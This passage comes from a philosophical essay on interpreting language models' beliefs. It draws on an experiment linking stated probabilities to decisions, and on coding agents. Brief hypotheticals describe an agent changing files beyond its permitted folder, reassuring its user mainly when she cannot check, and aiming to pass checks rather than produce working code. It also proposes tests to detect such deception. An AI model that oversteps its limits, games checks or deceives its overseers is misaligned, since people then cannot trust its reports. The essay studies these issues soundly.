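With a 15 per cent chance of winning, the bet that wins 9 points has an average gain of 0.15 × 9, or 1.35 points, and an average loss of 0.85 points, so it is worth taking. The bet that wins 4 points is not worth taking, because its average gain is 0.6 points and its average loss is the same 0.85. If a model outputs "15 per cent" and then chooses as in the last column, its choices match what Ruth would expect from its sentence.

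Smolin and Wilder didn't simply take the stated percentage as the model's belief. They supposed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that all sixteen answers depend on it with some randomness. If they had let the answers depend on *z* in any way at all, a single number could have encoded any behaviour whatever. They therefore required that a higher *z* always make the model more likely to screen the patient or take the bet. For these yes-or-no decisions, they used the rule

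log-odds of choosing yes = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The model is equally likely to choose yes or no when the log-odds of *z* equal −*α*/*β*, and this value of *z* is its threshold for the decision. *β* measures how sharply its choices change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one third. If *β* is 1, the model says yes 67 per cent of the time when *z* is 50 per cent, and 33 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent. If *β* is 4, these figures become 94 and 6 per cent. The second model is much easier to predict, because it comes close to following a strict rule.

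Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* for each decision from about four fifths of the cases, including some that they used to decide when to stop fitting. For each of the remaining cases, about 100 in each domain, they estimated *z* from the model's three statements about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the statements from the decisions.

They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and checking whether their method ranked each pair correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. The method was right about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the capable models, but much less often for the weaker ones. For the best models, the stated percentage alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave combined.

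These models might seem consistent only because the same facts drive every answer. Even a system with no beliefs would give an old patient with diabetes a higher percentage and recommend screening more often. An interpretationist would not see this as an objection, because a belief about the patient is supposed to carry such facts into many different choices. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions drew on knowledge that the hidden number left out. If so, the decisions would have helped predict who really had the disease even after accounting for the hidden number. For the capable models, the decisions hardly helped. Adding a second hidden number also did not improve predictions of the answers.

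### "Sixty per cent" and no bet

Arka Pal and colleagues, however, concluded in 2025 that language models' confidence doesn't align with their actions. Smolin and Wilder cite this work as one reason to doubt that models are coherent enough to have beliefs. But they reply that people are inconsistent in similar ways, so the question is how much order remains despite the inconsistency.

Both findings could be correct. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of being ill and then declines a bet on the illness that wins 2 points or loses 1. The two answers seem to conflict, because the bet is worth taking at any probability above one third. But the model may accept such bets whenever its stated probability is above 70 per cent and decline them otherwise. In that case its answers reflect a single belief, but it uses a different threshold from the one in its instructions.

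Smolin and Wilder found this kind of pattern in the less capable models, which often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models showed hardly any such difference. An interpreter who knows about the habit can allow for it, just as someone familiar with Mrs Malaprop's speech can tell that by "epitaph" she means "epithet". Someone relying only on ordinary English will wrongly expect the model to take the bet.

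An interpreter can allow for a model's habit only if the habit is steady. The weaker models' choices were noisy as well as shifted, and adjusting the threshold can't remove noise. A defender of Pal and colleagues could add that most users won't study a model's betting habits before relying on what it says.

### Is an answer an action?

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, every "decision" was a choice between two printed options, made after the model had written out its reasoning. No model screened a patient, voted in a game of Werewolf or lost any points. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of sentence predicts another, but it doesn't show that a model's sentences predict what it does in the world.

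This distinction is hard to draw in a conversation. Smith and colleagues point out that the best evidence that a person is lying is an action that contradicts her words, as when someone who claims to have no money pays for dinner in cash. If a system produces only text, an interpreter can easily catch it contradicting itself, but can't tell which of the two contradictory sentences expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues study deception, but Ruth has the same problem even if the model isn't trying to mislead her.

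Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced the outputs that language models do, we would take them to be acting for reasons. We would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed their words achieved that. He asks whether language models also act for reasons and, if so, exactly what action each is performing. For example, a model that writes "Recommend screening for CKD" could be giving advice about a patient or just filling in a form. These two actions would have different consequences if the model later controlled a clinic's appointments.

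Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that text gives enough room for action, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They mention games in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In these games, a player makes an offer by writing it. This seems right, because the rest of the game depends on what the player writes, whereas nothing depended on the answers in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

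Coding agents provide better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents often write a plan as a list and then follow it, dividing the work into parts, running tests and trying again when something fails. Ruth can compare each item in the plan with a record of the commands the agent ran.

However, the record can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose Ruth tells the agent to change files in only one folder, and it writes that it will but then changes a file in another. It may have misjudged where the folder ended, taken her later request to "fix whatever is broken" as permission, or put finishing the job above keeping within its limits. Smith and colleagues warn that such behaviour outside the laboratory can be at least as hard to explain as behaviour in artificial tests, because so many things could have caused it.

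### What the agent expects of Ruth

When Kurt said "Es regnet" to Ruth, he chose his words because of how he expected her to understand them. Smolin and Wilder's method does not require a model to have any expectations about its reader. The hidden number is about the patient, and the observer does all the interpreting.

Ruth can rely on a one-sided link, as a farmer relies on dark clouds to predict rain although the clouds have no expectations of him. This may be enough if she only wants to know whether the tests will run. But it isn't enough for Davidson's account of error, in which a speaker misuses a word when it defeats her own intention to be understood. If the agent has no such intention, its sentence could be a bad predictor but not a misuse.

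An agent that does have expectations about Ruth is more like a speaker, but it can also mislead her in a way that clouds can't. If it expects her to stop checking once she reads that it will run the tests, it can tell her that to get her to stop. The deception would work because she has relied on the link between what the agent writes and what it does.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a deceiver takes account of what others think. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play once it is outside. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Ruth could run a similar test by telling the agent in some tasks that she reads only its messages, and in others that she reads the full record of its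 commands. If the agent reassures her mainly when she can't check, it is probably responding to what it expects her to believe.

An interpreter can also learn from how the agent responds to its own failures. Bem corrected himself when he noticed that he had said "gavagai" for a hedgehog. If Ruth shows the agent that it merged without testing, an apology is weak evidence that it had meant to test, since an apology is only another sentence and models apologise readily. The agent gives better evidence if it undoes the merge, runs the tests and then merges again, especially if nobody told it to.

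### Which speaker is she interpreting?

Kurt remains the same person, so what Ruth learns about him on Saturday helps her on Tuesday. With a language model, it isn't obvious what holds the beliefs. They might belong to the model itself, whose internal settings are the same in every conversation, to a persona (a character the model takes on), or to a single conversation.

Goldstein and Lederman favour the last answer. In their view, each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models. They consider, as a reply, the same idea that each conversation is its own agent. If someone asks for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, perhaps the first agent wants to write a good poem, while the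 second wants to win the game and has no interest in poetry.

They also consider the reply that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, guides the model in all the conversations. A model that says different things on different days would then be saying things it doesn't believe. This could be true in some cases, but an interpreter who explained every inconsistency this way could never discover that a model had no stable beliefs.

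Dividing the model into many agents also has a drawback. If every conversation is a new agent, what Ruth learned yesterday was about a different agent. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters, using two models that were not among the strongest. For each of 30 cases in each domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the unknown was. After each piece, it gave a percentage five separate times. About half of the variation in its percentages for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

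The model's decisions followed a similar pattern. Statements usually predicted a decision better when both came after the same piece of reasoning, but statements that came after different reasoning still helped. So the model and the conversation both matter, much as speakers in general and the particular partner both did in Hawkins and colleagues' account of people. In Davidson's terms, Ruth can form a prior theory from earlier conversations with the model, but she should be ready to revise it as soon as the agent starts to reason about her program.

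She also has to know how long the agent lasts. Goldstein and Levinstein say that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. If the agent writes "I'll run the tests tomorrow" and the record of that sentence is gone by morning, no promise carries over to the new session. A colleague who forgot could still recognise the promise as hers when Ruth reminded her. A program that stores plans, as in Smallville, can carry the sentence over to the next day. The stored sentence reports the agent's intention, and the intention might not survive without it.

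### The next case

Ruth wants to know what the agent will do in circumstances neither of them has met. Suppose it has run the tests before each of its last fifty merges, all small. This record fits both "it tests before merging" and "it tests before merging small changes". A and B faced the same difficulty after five rainy Fridays at Luigi's. People who work together can usually count on finding the same continuation natural. A model that learned from human writing may share many of our judgements about what counts as going on in the same way, but Ruth can't assume it shares them all.

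Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on this point. They fitted their method to two of the three forms of decision, such as stated thresholds and bets, and used it to predict answers in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then tested the method on a new form and a new domain together. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, but for the weaker ones they were much worse than when the method had been fitted to the same kind of decision.

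This is more than a list of past answers could provide, and it suggests that an observer can anticipate how the capable models will behave in new circumstances. However, the new circumstances were not very different from the earlier ones. Whether the case involved a patient or a game of Werewolf, the model still read a description, reasoned about one yes-or-no question and picked an option. Smolin and Wilder leave to later research whether beliefs predict behaviour equally well in other kinds of task. In a task that takes hours, for example, an agent may come across instructions in a file, run short of time or find that a tool has stopped working.

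*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers should deliberately vary such circumstances. It suggests changing the model's training or standing instructions, the wording of requests, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still use. Ruth might check whether the agent still runs the tests when they take an hour instead of a minute, or when the record no longer includes her earlier message praising careful testing.

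Varying the circumstances can also show whether a sentence reflects belief or mere acceptance. Friedman and Duede borrow this distinction, in which accepting something means treating it as true for practical purposes. Someone who thinks a ladder is safe may still treat it as unsafe when a child wants to climb it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on evidence. If the agent's file contains the sentence "The old tests are reliable", Ruth can find out whether the agent believes this or merely accepts it by raising the stakes without changing the evidence.

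She has to be careful how she does this. Smith and colleagues point out that a model's apparent beliefs depend on context much more than a person's or an animal's do, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a part. If Ruth writes "This program controls a hospital's ventilators", she may raise the stakes, change what the agent believes about the program, or lead the agent to play a careful engineer. We can be fairly sure that animals want food and safety, and can work out what they believe from what they do, but a model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

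Goldstein and Levinstein also report an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that current training gives models shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a real ability to weigh norms against each other. If he is right, an agent that reliably does what it says it will in ordinary work may stop doing so when two instructions conflict. Fifty successful merges would then be poor evidence of how the agent will act when Ruth asks for both speed and care.

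### Looking inside

An interpreter of a language model can use more than its behaviour, because developers can record every number inside the model as it writes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with a difference between Davidson and Lewis. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. In a 1974 reply, Lewis imagined an interpreter who can start from all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody could collect all those facts about a person, but developers have something close to them for a model.

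Chalmers would like researchers to use such facts for what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. This record would have to show more than which concepts are active. If the concepts of testing and merging are both active in Ruth's agent, it may be representing that it will test before merging or that it will merge without testing. Even the thought "the tests have passed" could be a belief, a goal or a supposition, and each would lead to a different action.

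Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods can make these distinctions. One common method is the probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a text from the model's internal numbers alone. Researchers give it the numbers for sentences labelled true or false, then check whether it can sort new sentences. An early probe failed when the new sentences contained negations, so it hadn't detected anything as general as truth. Later research has overcome many such problems. But a probe that sorts sentences well may still be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true, because the two usually coincide. It also can't easily distinguish a belief from something the model only accepts.

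Friedman and Duede therefore want to begin with behaviour across many contexts. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they argue that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather on its own, and that one has to see birds flying before asking how feathers help. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence, because they think behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people, while access to models' internal workings is perfect.

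Friedman and Duede are right to begin by interpreting what an agent does, because a researcher can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent. To build a probe for the intention to run the tests, she needs examples in which an agent had the intention and examples in which it didn't, and she can't label them without interpreting what the agent did. Smith and colleagues describe the same obstacle to building a deception detector.

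But Ruth may not be able to work out the agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Suppose the agent has always run the tests, but in every task so far it has also had some sign that a person would check its work. Its goal could be a working program or just passing the check. She could find out which by giving it a task with no sign of a check, at some risk to the program. If researchers had already found an internal difference between these two kinds of agent in safer tasks, she could look for that first.

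Even if beliefs and desires only have to explain behaviour, Ruth could use the numbers inside the agent to learn about behaviour she hasn't yet seen. This is compatible with Davidson's view that there is nothing more to what a speaker means or believes than a fully informed interpreter could learn. Such an interpreter would know what the agent is disposed to do in situations that haven't arisen, and Ruth doesn't.
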